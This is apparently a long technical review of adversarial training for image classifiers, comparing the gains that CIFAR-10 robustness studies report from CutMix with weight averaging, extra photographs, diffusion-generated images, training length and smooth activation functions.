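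### The interaction in a two-by-two table

Rebuffi and colleagues don't state the robust accuracy of CutMix without averaging, the last number needed to measure the interaction, but it can be calculated from another experiment. An ensemble of two separately trained CutMix networks had 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than a single network, so the single network had 52.53%. That network can't have used averaging, because a single CutMix network with averaging had 57.50%.

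| | Without averaging | With averaging | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | +0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | +4.97 |
| Effect of CutMix | −1.13 | +3.06 | |

CutMix and weight averaging together gain 3.84 points. Alone, CutMix loses 1.13 points and weight averaging gains 0.78, so their separate effects add up to a loss of 0.35. The interaction between them is therefore 4.19 points.

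This interaction is too large to be due to chance. In the preprint, ten weight-averaged networks for each augmentation scored 54.44 ± 0.39% with pad-and-crop and 57.50 ± 0.24% with CutMix. If unaveraged networks vary as much, an interaction estimated from four single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. The interaction's exact size is less certain, because the CutMix score without averaging is inferred. In the training curves, the best unaveraged CutMix checkpoint is roughly level with pad-and-crop under a 40-step PGD attack, which would reduce the interaction to about 3 points. In the preprint's tests with a fixed patch size, averaging improved CutMix by 3.14 points, which implies an interaction of 2.4.

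One-at-a-time ablation starts from pad-and-crop without averaging, so it measures only the −1.13 from adding CutMix and the +0.78 from adding averaging. An experimenter would discard CutMix and keep averaging. Gowal and colleagues tested their augmentations this way and combined only the changes that had worked alone, so they could not see that a rejected augmentation had become useful. They would have seen this if they had added the rejected augmentations back to the finished recipe.

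The credit each ingredient gets again depends on the order in which they are tested. CutMix appears to contribute 3.06 of the 3.84 points if weight averaging is added first, but to cause a loss if CutMix is added first. The Shapley value, which is the mean contribution over both orders, is 2.9 points for weight averaging and 1.0 for CutMix.

The best averaging length also depends on the augmentation. Pad-and-crop did best at τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch, while CutMix kept improving up to 0.999. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.999 as their general setting, which suited CutMix better. Their retrained pad-and-crop WRN-34-20 scored 55.69%, compared with 56.82% for Gowal's network of the same size, which used a shorter average. CutMix reached 59.25% on that network, 3.56 points above the retrained baseline but only 2.43 above Gowal's result.

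### Do the snapshots make different mistakes?

To test the ensemble explanation more directly, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one training run without weight averaging. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy, but of the 10,000 test images, each failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly, so an ensemble could correct many errors. They give no matching count for pad-and-crop, so the figure doesn't establish that CutMix makes snapshots more diverse.

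An ensemble of two separately trained pad-and-crop networks scored 55.69%. Rebuffi and colleagues compare this with 54.44% for a single network, a gain of 1.25 points, but that single network used weight averaging. If the ensemble's members were unaveraged, as they were for CutMix, the gain over a single unaveraged network was 2.03 points. CutMix's gain of 3.82 points is still larger, but by less than Rebuffi and colleagues suggest.

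The type of augmentation also matters. MixUp worked best at α = 0.2, which leaves most images close to the originals, whereas Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches about 20 pixels wide. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that augmentations for adversarial training have to preserve low-level features such as local texture, which MixUp's blending destroys and patching mostly leaves intact. They tested RandAugment's operations one at a time and found that inverting the colours did 5 to 7 points worse than the median operation. Posterizing and solarizing, which also distort pixel values, did up to 4.2 and 2.2 points worse. Removing these three operations raised RandAugment with weight averaging from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix raised it further to 58.09%.

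### Larger networks and other datasets

All the networks in this table use averaging, so the gains measure what CutMix adds to an averaged network.

| Setting | Pad-and-crop, robust | CutMix, robust | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.76 | −2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.28 | −1.33 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.06 | +1.77 |
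| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.90 | +1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, Euclidean budget | 72.56% | 76.12% | 3.56 | +2.75 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% | 1.75 | +3.92 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% | 2.62 | +6.11 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.83% | 23.83% | 2.00 | +0.42 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% | 0.49 | +1.65 |

The 60.07% was a record for CIFAR-10 without extra data. CutMix also made the WRN-28-10 slightly more robust than the pad-and-crop WRN-70-16, which has seven times as many weights. It improved the robustness of the two small ResNets less and reduced their clean accuracy, perhaps because they lack the capacity to fit the harder images. The gain on SVHN is small enough to be due to chance. CutMix suits that dataset poorly because the images often contain several digits, and a pasted patch can make it unclear which digit the label refers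 to.

When training included 500,000 extra photographs, CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the WRN-70-16's from 65.88% to 66.56%. The WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix is the top entry in the RobustBench snapshot described earlier, and CutMix accounts for only about 0.7 points of its score.

### Augmentation without averaging

A later study disputes the idea that augmentation needs averaging. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, argue that earlier schemes failed because they were badly matched to the network. They measure an augmentation's hardness by how much it lowers the robust accuracy of a network trained without augmentation:

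$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on ordinary test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on augmented test images}}$$

Their reference network scored 46.93% on ordinary test images. A rotation that lowers this to 30% has a hardness of 1.56. In their experiments, harder augmentation reduced robust overfitting and at first raised robust accuracy, though it usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Past a limit that depended on network size, both accuracies fell. The best Cutout patch was 8 pixels wide for a very narrow Wide ResNet and 20 for a ResNet-18.

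Increasing diversity by drawing each image's transformation from a larger pool, at the same hardness, improved both clean and robust accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports a similar pattern on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. Single operations from RandAugment helped little, but a varied pool helped, even when it included three operations that were harmful alone. This conflicts with Rebuffi's finding that removing three harmful operations helped.

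Li and Spratling built a scheme called IDBH from these findings. It flips the image, crops a random region and moves it to a random position, applies one colour or shape change, and sometimes erases a patch. They tested it and several older schemes on a ResNet-18, with and without weight averaging. The table gives AutoAttack results for the best checkpoints, averaged over three runs.

| Augmentation, ResNet-18 | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
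|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop | 48.21% | 49.18% | 0.97 |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 50.18% | 1.00 |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 50.57% | 0.84 |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 49.53% | 0.38 |
| IDBH, weak version | 50.34% | 51.73% | 1.39 |
| IDBH, strong version | 50.74% | 51.49% | 0.75 |

In this test, CutMix helps about as much without weight averaging as with it. It gains 1.52 points without averaging and 1.39 with it, an interaction of −0.13 with a standard error of about 0.4. The gain with averaging is close to the 1.76 points that Rebuffi's team measured on a ResNet-18, so the two studies' results differ mainly for CutMix without averaging. Li and Spratling tuned CutMix for this network and chose a gentler setting, in which most patches are either very small or nearly as large as the image, while Rebuffi's team drew the patch area uniformly. This difference and the difference in network size are both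 possible explanations, and no published experiment separates them.

AutoAugment seemed to improve robustness in an earlier paper by Tack and colleagues mostly because the attacks used to test it were weak. Li and Spratling found that it clearly improved accuracy under PGD-10 late in training, but not under the stronger AutoAttack. At the end of training, the AutoAugment ResNet-18 scored 48.71%, only half a point above the early-stopped baseline. On the narrow Wide ResNet, the checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 was less robust than the final network.

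### Whether the baselines are comparable

The strongest evidence for augmentation alone comes from a WRN-34-10, where IDBH raised robust accuracy by 2.41 points and clean accuracy by 2.71 points without weight averaging. The baselines in the two studies have almost the same robust accuracy but were trained with different recipes.

| | Rebuffi and colleagues | Li and Spratling |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-28-10 | WRN-34-10 |
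| Loss | TRADES | Plain PGD training |
| Epochs and batch size | 400, 512 | 200, 128 |
| Images used to choose the checkpoint | 1,024 validation images | Test images |
| Pad-and-crop, no averaging | 53.66% | 53.42% |
| Augmentation, no averaging | 52.53% (CutMix) | 55.83% (IDBH, strong) |
| Pad-and-crop, averaging | 54.44% | not reported |
| Augmentation, averaging | 57.50% (CutMix) | 57.70% (IDBH, weak) |

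Scores from one column can't serve as a baseline for the other, but the gains within each column are meaningful. Li and Spratling's baseline wasn't weak. Its 53.42% is one to two points higher than Pang's and Gowal's results for plain PGD training on a WRN-34-10, and choosing checkpoints on test images probably explains only a few tenths of a point. They tuned IDBH over a grid of 80 combinations and left pad-and-crop at its usual setting, but they didn't repeat that search for the WRN-34-10, so picking the luckiest of many settings can't explain the gain there.

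Augmentation alone can therefore improve robustness, but it may still interact with weight averaging in large networks. The WRN-34-10 column has no pad-and-crop network with averaging, and its two IDBH scores come from different versions of the scheme, so the rise from 55.83% to 57.70% combines the effects of averaging and gentler augmentation. IDBH also didn't remove the need for early stopping, since the unaveraged WRN-34-10 fell to 54.01% by the end of training. The decline is smaller on a ResNet-18, where *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also found a gap of less than a point between the best and final checkpoints with IDBH. *AROID* (2023) replaces the hand-designed search with a second network that learns which augmentation to apply to each image.

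Weight averaging doesn't always make an augmentation improve robustness. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) used a fast two-step training method that already includes averaging. Its ResNet-18 reached 50.00% robust accuracy with pad-and-crop, 48.11% with AutoAugment and 41.57% with CutMix. A variant of the network with SiLU and several other changes reached 47.65% with CutMix. Rebuffi's recipe also used SiLU and trained for 400 epochs instead of 110, so the interaction between augmentation and averaging may depend on other ingredients that Rebuffi's table holds fixed.

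Addepalli and colleagues made AutoAugment useful by training on plain and augmented copies of each image together, with separate batch normalisation for each kind. With two augmented copies, robust accuracy rose to 51.71% and clean accuracy rose from 82.41% to 85.99%. In a version with three augmented copies, sharing one set of normalisation layers reduced robust accuracy from 51.81% to 43.57%. It is unclear how much of the robustness gain comes from AutoAugment, because the control that replaces one augmented copy with a second plain copy has a robust accuracy of 49.88% in one of their tables and 51.30% in another. The network trained with one AutoAugment copy reached about 51.3%, so if the higher control figure is right, AutoAugment improved clean accuracy but not robustness in that comparison.

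## Extra images, real and generated

Augmentation only modifies CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Adding new images has raised robust accuracy much further, by at least six points with the better image sources. But runs with new images usually also train longer and in larger batches, so part of each reported gain may come from the extra computation.

### Half a million unlabelled photographs

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures found through keyword searches. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of that collection, but most of the other pictures show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

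To find the relevant ones, they trained a WRN-28-10 to sort pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else. The training examples for the eleventh class were a million random pictures whose search keywords did not occur in CIFAR-10. They removed every picture that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, which left about 66 million candidates. For each CIFAR-10 class, they kept the 50,000 candidates that the network assigned to it most confidently. A separate network, trained normally on CIFAR-10 to 96.0% accuracy, supplied the pseudo-labels. Finally, they trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on batches that were half CIFAR-10 images and half new ones.

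Many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90% to 95% of the selected pictures were relevant. To test how much the irrelevant ones mattered, they trained a smaller network on selections diluted with random pictures. The network gained almost as much robustness when 80% of the pictures came from the original selection as when all of them did, and it still gained noticeably at 50%. Random pictures alone gave almost no benefit.

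With the extra photographs, the WRN-28-10 had 62.5% robust accuracy under a tuned PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the released TRADES network. The gain from the photographs depends on the baseline. When Carmon and colleagues trained the same network with the same settings but without the photographs, robust accuracy declined late in training and ended at 50.8% (another table in the paper gives 47.5%). With Zhang's settings and early stopping, still without the photographs, it reached 54.1%. The photographs therefore added 8.4 points to an early-stopped network and 12 to 15 points to an overfitted one. The larger gains partly reflect overfitting that early stopping would have prevented.

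Pseudo-labels worked almost as well as true labels. SVHN comes with 531,000 additional labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could compare the two. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the additional images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier trained on only 8,000 labels produced pseudo-labels good enough to match fully supervised training on all 50,000.

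The photographs also did far more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Adding them to ordinary training raised clean accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%.

### Why robustness needs more images but few labels

Carmon and colleagues explain this with a simple model from earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues. Each image is a vector of d numbers, x = yμ + ξ, where the label y is +1 or −1, μ is a fixed signal and ξ is random noise. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, and the best θ points along μ. An attacker who can change every number by up to ε can lower the correct class's score by ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of θ. Small estimation errors spread across thousands of coordinates barely affect clean accuracy, but they all add to ‖θ‖₁ and so increase how far the attacker can lower the score.

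Suppose n₀ labelled images are enough for a useful ordinary classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a robust one needs more images by a factor of roughly ε²√(d/n₀), which grows with the number of dimensions. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional images don't need labels. They use the ordinary classifier to assign pseudo-labels ỹ to ñ new images, then average the products of pseudo-label and image:

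$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_{i} \tilde y_i x_i = \Big(\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i y_i\Big)\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i \xi_i$$

The bracket is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. It is positive when the classifier is right more than half the time, so the first term points along μ. The second term is noise, which shrinks as the number of images grows. Wrong labels weaken the signal without changing its direction. Irrelevant images also weaken it, and if only a fraction α of the new images are relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α².

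### Quantity, selection and mixing

In their 2020 study, Gowal and colleagues added Carmon's photographs to plain PGD training, and the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 rose from 50.80% to 58.41%. This 7.6-point gain is larger than the 6.0 points they got from a recipe combining five ingredients, including a network five times as large.

They also repeated Carmon's selection with a different classifier and varied the number of images.

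| Extra photographs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, Carmon's selection | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, new selection | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000, new selection | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images gained 1.83 points, while repeating the selection with another classifier gained 0.71. Adding a second half-million images then lowered the result by 0.23 points. Gowal and colleagues conclude that these images did harm, because a larger selection has to include less relevant pictures, but the drop is no larger than the variation between runs, and they had not yet applied the best mixing ratio.

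The mixing ratio sets how much of each training batch comes from the extra images. Carmon and colleagues had used half. With their photographs, the results were:

| Share of extra images in each batch | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.80% |
| 10% | 51.79% |
| 30% | 56.58% |
| 50% | 58.41% |
| 60% | 59.04% |
| 70% | 59.36% |
| 80% | 59.13% |
| 90% | 58.06% |

Raising the share from the usual 50% to 70% gained 0.95 points. On the set of a million images, the same change gained 1.32 points and brought the result to about 60.2%, higher than any in the selection table. Gowal and colleagues didn't report a result for the new selection of 500,000 images at the 70% share, so the value of the second 500,000 remains unknown.

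### How much of the gain is computation?

Besides using extra photographs, the run behind the 7.6-point gain had a batch size of 1,024 instead of the baseline's 128 and trained for 400 epochs instead of 200. In this work an epoch means 50,000 images from any source, so the run with extra photographs processed 20 million images and the baseline 10 million. With the half-and-half mix, each CIFAR-10 image still appeared 200 times, as in the baseline, and each extra photograph appeared 20 times.

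Gowal and colleagues report a fairer comparison in their appendix tables. With batches of 1,024 and 200 epochs in both cases, robust accuracy was 50.60% without the photographs and 57.37% with them. The photographs therefore added about 6.8 points at equal computation, and the longer run accounts for most of the rest.

But the answer depends on how long the models are trained. The models in the next table were trained with the usual batch size for each setting, which is 128 without extra images and 1,024 with them.

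| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With extra photographs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% | 6.6 |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% | 8.3 |
| 800 | – | 56.98% | – |

The benefits of new images and longer training depend on each other. Going from 200 to 400 epochs helped only when the training set included the new photographs, which delay robust overfitting and so let the network benefit from the extra epochs. The photographs' measured benefit was less than half as large at 100 epochs as at 400.

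### Images from a generator

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Researchers were already looking for a substitute by then, and Rebuffi and colleagues used generative models in their March 2021 preprint. These networks produce new images that resemble their training data. The team chose only generators trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so the experiment used no additional photographs.

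Samples from DDPM, a diffusion model, helped most. DDPM learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many small steps. A million DDPM samples raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 60.73%, a gain of 6.29 points. Samples from BigGAN, whose generator learns to make images that a second network classifies as real, added 1.55 points. Samples from VDVAE, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, added 1.07.

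Adding half a million real photographs with the same recipe improved the result by 8.6 points. The gain from generated images was therefore about three quarters as large, and the proportion was the same on a WRN-70-16.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, added two more sources of generated images. One was StyleGAN2, a later relative of BigGAN. The other was a deliberately crude generator. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of each class's 5,000 training images and drew random samples from it, which look like coloured blurs.

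| Source of a million images | FID | Nearest neighbour is another sample | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44% | – |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 99.65% | 55.37% | 0.93 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89% | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22% | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65% | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54% | 60.73% | 6.29 |

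FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of a pre-trained network's representations of generated and real images, and lower is better. It doesn't fully predict robustness. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but adding its images to training improved robustness by 2.6 points less.

The third column follows the robustness results more closely. For each of 10,000 samples, Gowal and colleagues looked for the most similar image among the training images, the test images and the other samples. An ideal generator would divide these nearest neighbours equally among the three groups. DDPM came closest to this, with 29% in the training set, 29% in the test set and 42% among its own samples. Most of BigGAN's samples were closest to another BigGAN sample. With MixUp, 90% of the blended images were closest to a training image and only 4% to a test image, so this kind of augmentation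 mostly adds images similar to those already in the training set.

### Why samples from the same data can help

These images help even though a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information beyond the training images and the assumptions built into its design. The results on pseudo-labels suggest that adversarial training doesn't lack information about classes, and an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images is already about 96% accurate on new ones. The robust network needs more points around which to learn to keep its prediction stable, and a good generator can provide them.

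In their 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues write the training objective as a mixture:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{train}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),g(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here D̂ is the generator's distribution, g is the ordinary classifier that supplies pseudo-labels, and α is the share of original images. For a network of limited size, training on generated images alone (α = 0) would work as well as training on unlimited real data if g labeled every realistic image correctly and the generator matched the true distribution of images.

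For a network of unlimited size, the generator needs only some chance of producing an image close to any realistic one, even if it doesn't match the true distribution. It also must not produce images that are adversarial to g, since those would receive conflicting labels. This explains how even coloured blurs could help a little. No real generator or classifier meets these conditions exactly, so they suggest what should matter but can't be used to predict the size of the gain.

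Several experiments fit this account. When Gowal and colleagues replaced the 95.68% accurate labelling network with one that was 74.47% accurate, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy. That was 2.6 points lower than before but well above the 54.44% it reached without generated images. A network trained on a million DDPM samples and no original images reached 58.43%, so the generated set was more useful than the real photographs it came from. A network trained only on BigGAN samples reached just 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. It was robust on about 95% of unseen BigGAN samples, so it had learned to handle a narrow set of images that didn't represent the real ones.

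### Generated images and CutMix

CutMix had added about three points on networks with weight averaging, but it added much less once training included generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues tested two networks with CutMix, with generated images, with both, and with neither.

| Training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| With CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
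| With DDPM samples | 60.73% | 63.58% |
| With both | 60.73% | 64.20% |

Adding CutMix to a WRN-28-10 trained on DDPM samples did not improve robust accuracy, though it raised clean accuracy from 85.97% to 87.33%. On the WRN-70-16, it raised robust accuracy by 0.62 points. The robust accuracy gained by combining CutMix with generated images was smaller than the sum of their separate gains, by 3.1 points on the smaller network and 2.3 on the larger, probably because both reduce robust overfitting. By contrast, combining CutMix with weight averaging gained more than the sum of their separate gains.

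The gains from DDPM samples also reflect some changes in training. The runs without these samples used batches of 512, abrupt drops in the learning rate and 400 epochs, while the runs with them used batches of 1,024 and a cosine schedule. The preprint lists 800 epochs for the runs with DDPM samples, but the later paper lists 400 for what appear to be the same networks. These changes are unlikely to explain much of a six-point gain, since longer training and a cosine schedule both lowered robustness in the 2020 experiments on original images alone.

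In the largest runs of the 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million DDPM samples for 2,000 epochs. The WRN-70-16 reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.88% that the same type of network reached with real photographs. That is 2.5 points more than with a million samples and shorter training, but no run in the paper separates the effects of these two changes. A run of 2,000 epochs processes 100 million images, so the network saw each generated image about once at most.

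### A better diffusion model

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same training recipe but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. People can't tell the two models' images apart, but EDM has a better FID, 1.97 compared with DDPM's 3.17. The best network, a WRN-70-16, reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. It was the first adversarially trained network to exceed 70% robust and 90% clean accuracy without outside data. The best of the leaderboard models that Bunzel collected in 2026 has a robust accuracy 4.6 points higher.

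Apart from the images, Wang and colleagues used familiar ingredients: TRADES with β = 5, SiLU, weight averaging with τ = 0.995 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They did not use CutMix. Their runs varied in several ways and appear in the table beside the DDPM results.

| Network | Generator | Images | Batch size | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | DDPM | 100 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 63.38% |
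| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 67.17% |
| WRN-28-10 | EDM | 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 1 million | 1,024 | 400 or 800 | 63.58% |
| WRN-70-16 | DDPM | 100 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 65.54% |
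| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 5 million | 512 | 800 | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | EDM | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 70.69% |

The clearest evidence that a better generator helps comes from the two WRN-70-16 networks trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size. EDM leads by 4.6 points with half as many images. In the short runs with a million images, its lead is 2.0 points. Wang and colleagues also list a DDPM-based method from another paper that used the same number of images, batch size and epochs as their short run, and EDM leads it by 1.8 points. The better generator therefore seems to help more when training is long. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since five repeats of the short WRN-28-10 run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

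The switch from DDPM to EDM changed how the images were labeled as well as their quality. EDM generates images of a requested class, so the requested class serves as the label, whereas the DDPM images needed pseudo-labels. For sets of a million, Wang and colleagues also generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class. The change in labels probably mattered little on CIFAR-10, where pseudo-labels are accurate, but it may have mattered more on CIFAR-100, where classes are harder to tell apart and EDM led the same DDPM-based method by 4.3 to 5.0 points.

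Early stopping, which was worth eight points in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, became less important with generated images. In their 2021 paper, Gowal and colleagues described it as unnecessary with their cosine schedule, and Wang and colleagues later reported that EDM data eliminated robust overfitting. Removing early stopping from one of these newer recipes would probably have almost no effect, because the generated images already prevent the overfitting it was meant to limit.

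### What the generator was trained on

Leaderboards usually class generated images as "no extra data", which is accurate only if the generator itself saw no extra data. On Tiny ImageNet the rule makes a large difference. The 2021 paper used a DDPM trained on the full ImageNet and raised a WRN-28-10 from 21.56% to 26.66%. Wang and colleagues tried EDM both ways, each time with a million images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs:

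| Generated images for Tiny ImageNet | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM trained on Tiny ImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Images from the generator trained on Tiny ImageNet alone added 1.8 points, while images from the one trained on ImageNet added 9.7. The two runs also used different mixing ratios, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. Most of the benefit here came indirectly from the extra real photographs used to train the second generator.

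### Dividing the credit between images and computation

For a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the path from no generated images to the 2023 result can be split into three steps.

| Recipe | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 57.17% | – | – |
| Add a million DDPM images | 63.58% | 6.4 | batch size, schedule, perhaps twice the training |
| Replace them with a million EDM images | 65.54% | 2.0 | batch size, labels, selection, perhaps half the training |
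| Use 50 million EDM images for 2,000 epochs | 70.69% | 5.2 | five times the training, twice the batch size |

The last step mixes the effects of data and computation the most, and it is hard to see how to separate them completely. A run of 400 epochs processes only 20 million images, so it can't use all 50 million. A useful control would be to train on a million EDM images for 2,000 epochs. The closest run in Wang's table doubled the WRN-28-10's training length and batch size but kept a million images, and it gained just 0.6 points. Doubling both again and using 50 million images gained another 3.2 points.

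Repetition is a plausible reason. At the mixing ratios that Wang and colleagues report, each of a million generated images appears about 14 times in 400 epochs and about 28 times in 800. With 50 million images and 1,600 epochs, each appears 1.3 times on average. Adding more images may help little beyond some point. The WRN-28-10 did as well with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs (about five appearances per image) as with 50 million and 1,600 epochs.

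On CIFAR-10, then, the extra images seem to make the additional computation worthwhile. On ImageNet, which already has over a million training images, generated images and longer training partly substituted for each other. In the 2021 paper, five million generated images improved a ResNet-152 by 2.3 points after 100 epochs but only 0.9 after 200, and a smaller ResNet-50 gained just 0.2.

Comparisons by epochs also leave out the computation used to generate the images. EDM needs about 20 sampling steps per image, so 50 million images take about a billion steps, each with at least one pass through the diffusion model. Researchers can spread this computation over many training runs by reusing the images, but a recipe that uses them still takes more computation than a baseline trained for the same number of epochs.

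## Network shape and activation functions at matched size

The most robust network trained on generated images, a WRN-70-16, has 267 million parameters. Size accounts for part of its advantage, but researchers can also redesign a network without making it larger, by replacing its activation function, moving capacity from one part of the network to another, or changing its building blocks. On ImageNet, such changes have raised robust accuracy by up to 9 points. On CIFAR-10, the gains have mostly been between 0 and 3.5 points, and they tend to shrink when the rest of the training recipe is strong.

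### The case for smooth activation functions

An activation function transforms each number that passes from one layer to the next. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that this jump does more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because adversarial training uses gradients both to find the perturbation and to update the weights.

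To test the idea, they used a smooth approximation of ReLU called parametric softplus:

$$f_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big), \qquad f_\alpha'(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the curve stays close to ReLU, but the slope rises gradually, from 0.27 at x = −0.1 to 0.73 at x = 0.1.

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a single-step attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. In their first experiment, every network used ReLU in the forward pass, and only backpropagation varied. They replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth function when computing the attack, the weight update, both or neither, then measured robust accuracy against a 200-step PGD attack.

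| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The experiment covers all four combinations, so it also measures the interaction. The separate gains of 1.5 and 2.8 points add up to 4.3, close to the combined gain of 3.9. Extra computation did not work as well. A second attack step gained 0.6 points with ReLU, and training for twice as long lost 1.8.

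The gains grew when the networks also used smooth activation functions. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% robust accuracy. SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), reached 42.3%, 9.3 points more than ReLU, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher. A ReLU network three times as deep reached only 39.4%.

Most of these functions also differ from ReLU by giving a non-zero output for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues ruled this out as the main cause by testing a smooth function that returns zero for every negative input. It reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also varied a parameter of ELU, which is smooth only when that parameter equals 1. Raising it to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a version that stays smooth at every value of the parameter, lost at most 0.5 points.

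Smoothness therefore mattered in this recipe, since the differences are far larger than seed noise. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The SiLU network's accuracy levelled off as the attack grew longer, falling from 43.7% at 10 steps to 42.3% at 200, and smooth slopes also help an attacker. When Xie and colleagues gave a single-step attacker the smooth slope, the accuracy of an adversarially trained ReLU network fell by a further 0.7 points. But all of these networks were trained against a single-step attack, which has no later step to correct a poor gradient, so the benefit could be smaller with the ten-step training that is usual on CIFAR-10.

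### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

The ranking of activation functions changed when Xie and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10, even though they kept single-step training. On a ResNet-18, softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points under AutoAttack, and GELU, which is similar to SiLU, beat it by 0.7. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU, as did ELU. SiLU's training error was also 4.1 points higher than ReLU's, so the SiLU network was underfitting rather than overfitting.

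Both Pang et al. and the DeepMind study of more than 150 models used ten-step adversarial training. The table gives each activation function's robust accuracy minus ReLU's, in percentage points. Pang et al. measured robust accuracy under PGD-10, and the DeepMind study used its stronger set of attacks.

| Activation | Pang, ResNet-18 | DeepMind, WRN-28-10 | DeepMind, with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
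| Softplus | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.58 |
| SiLU | – | +0.60 | +1.13 |
| GELU | −1.37 | −0.14 | +0.96 |
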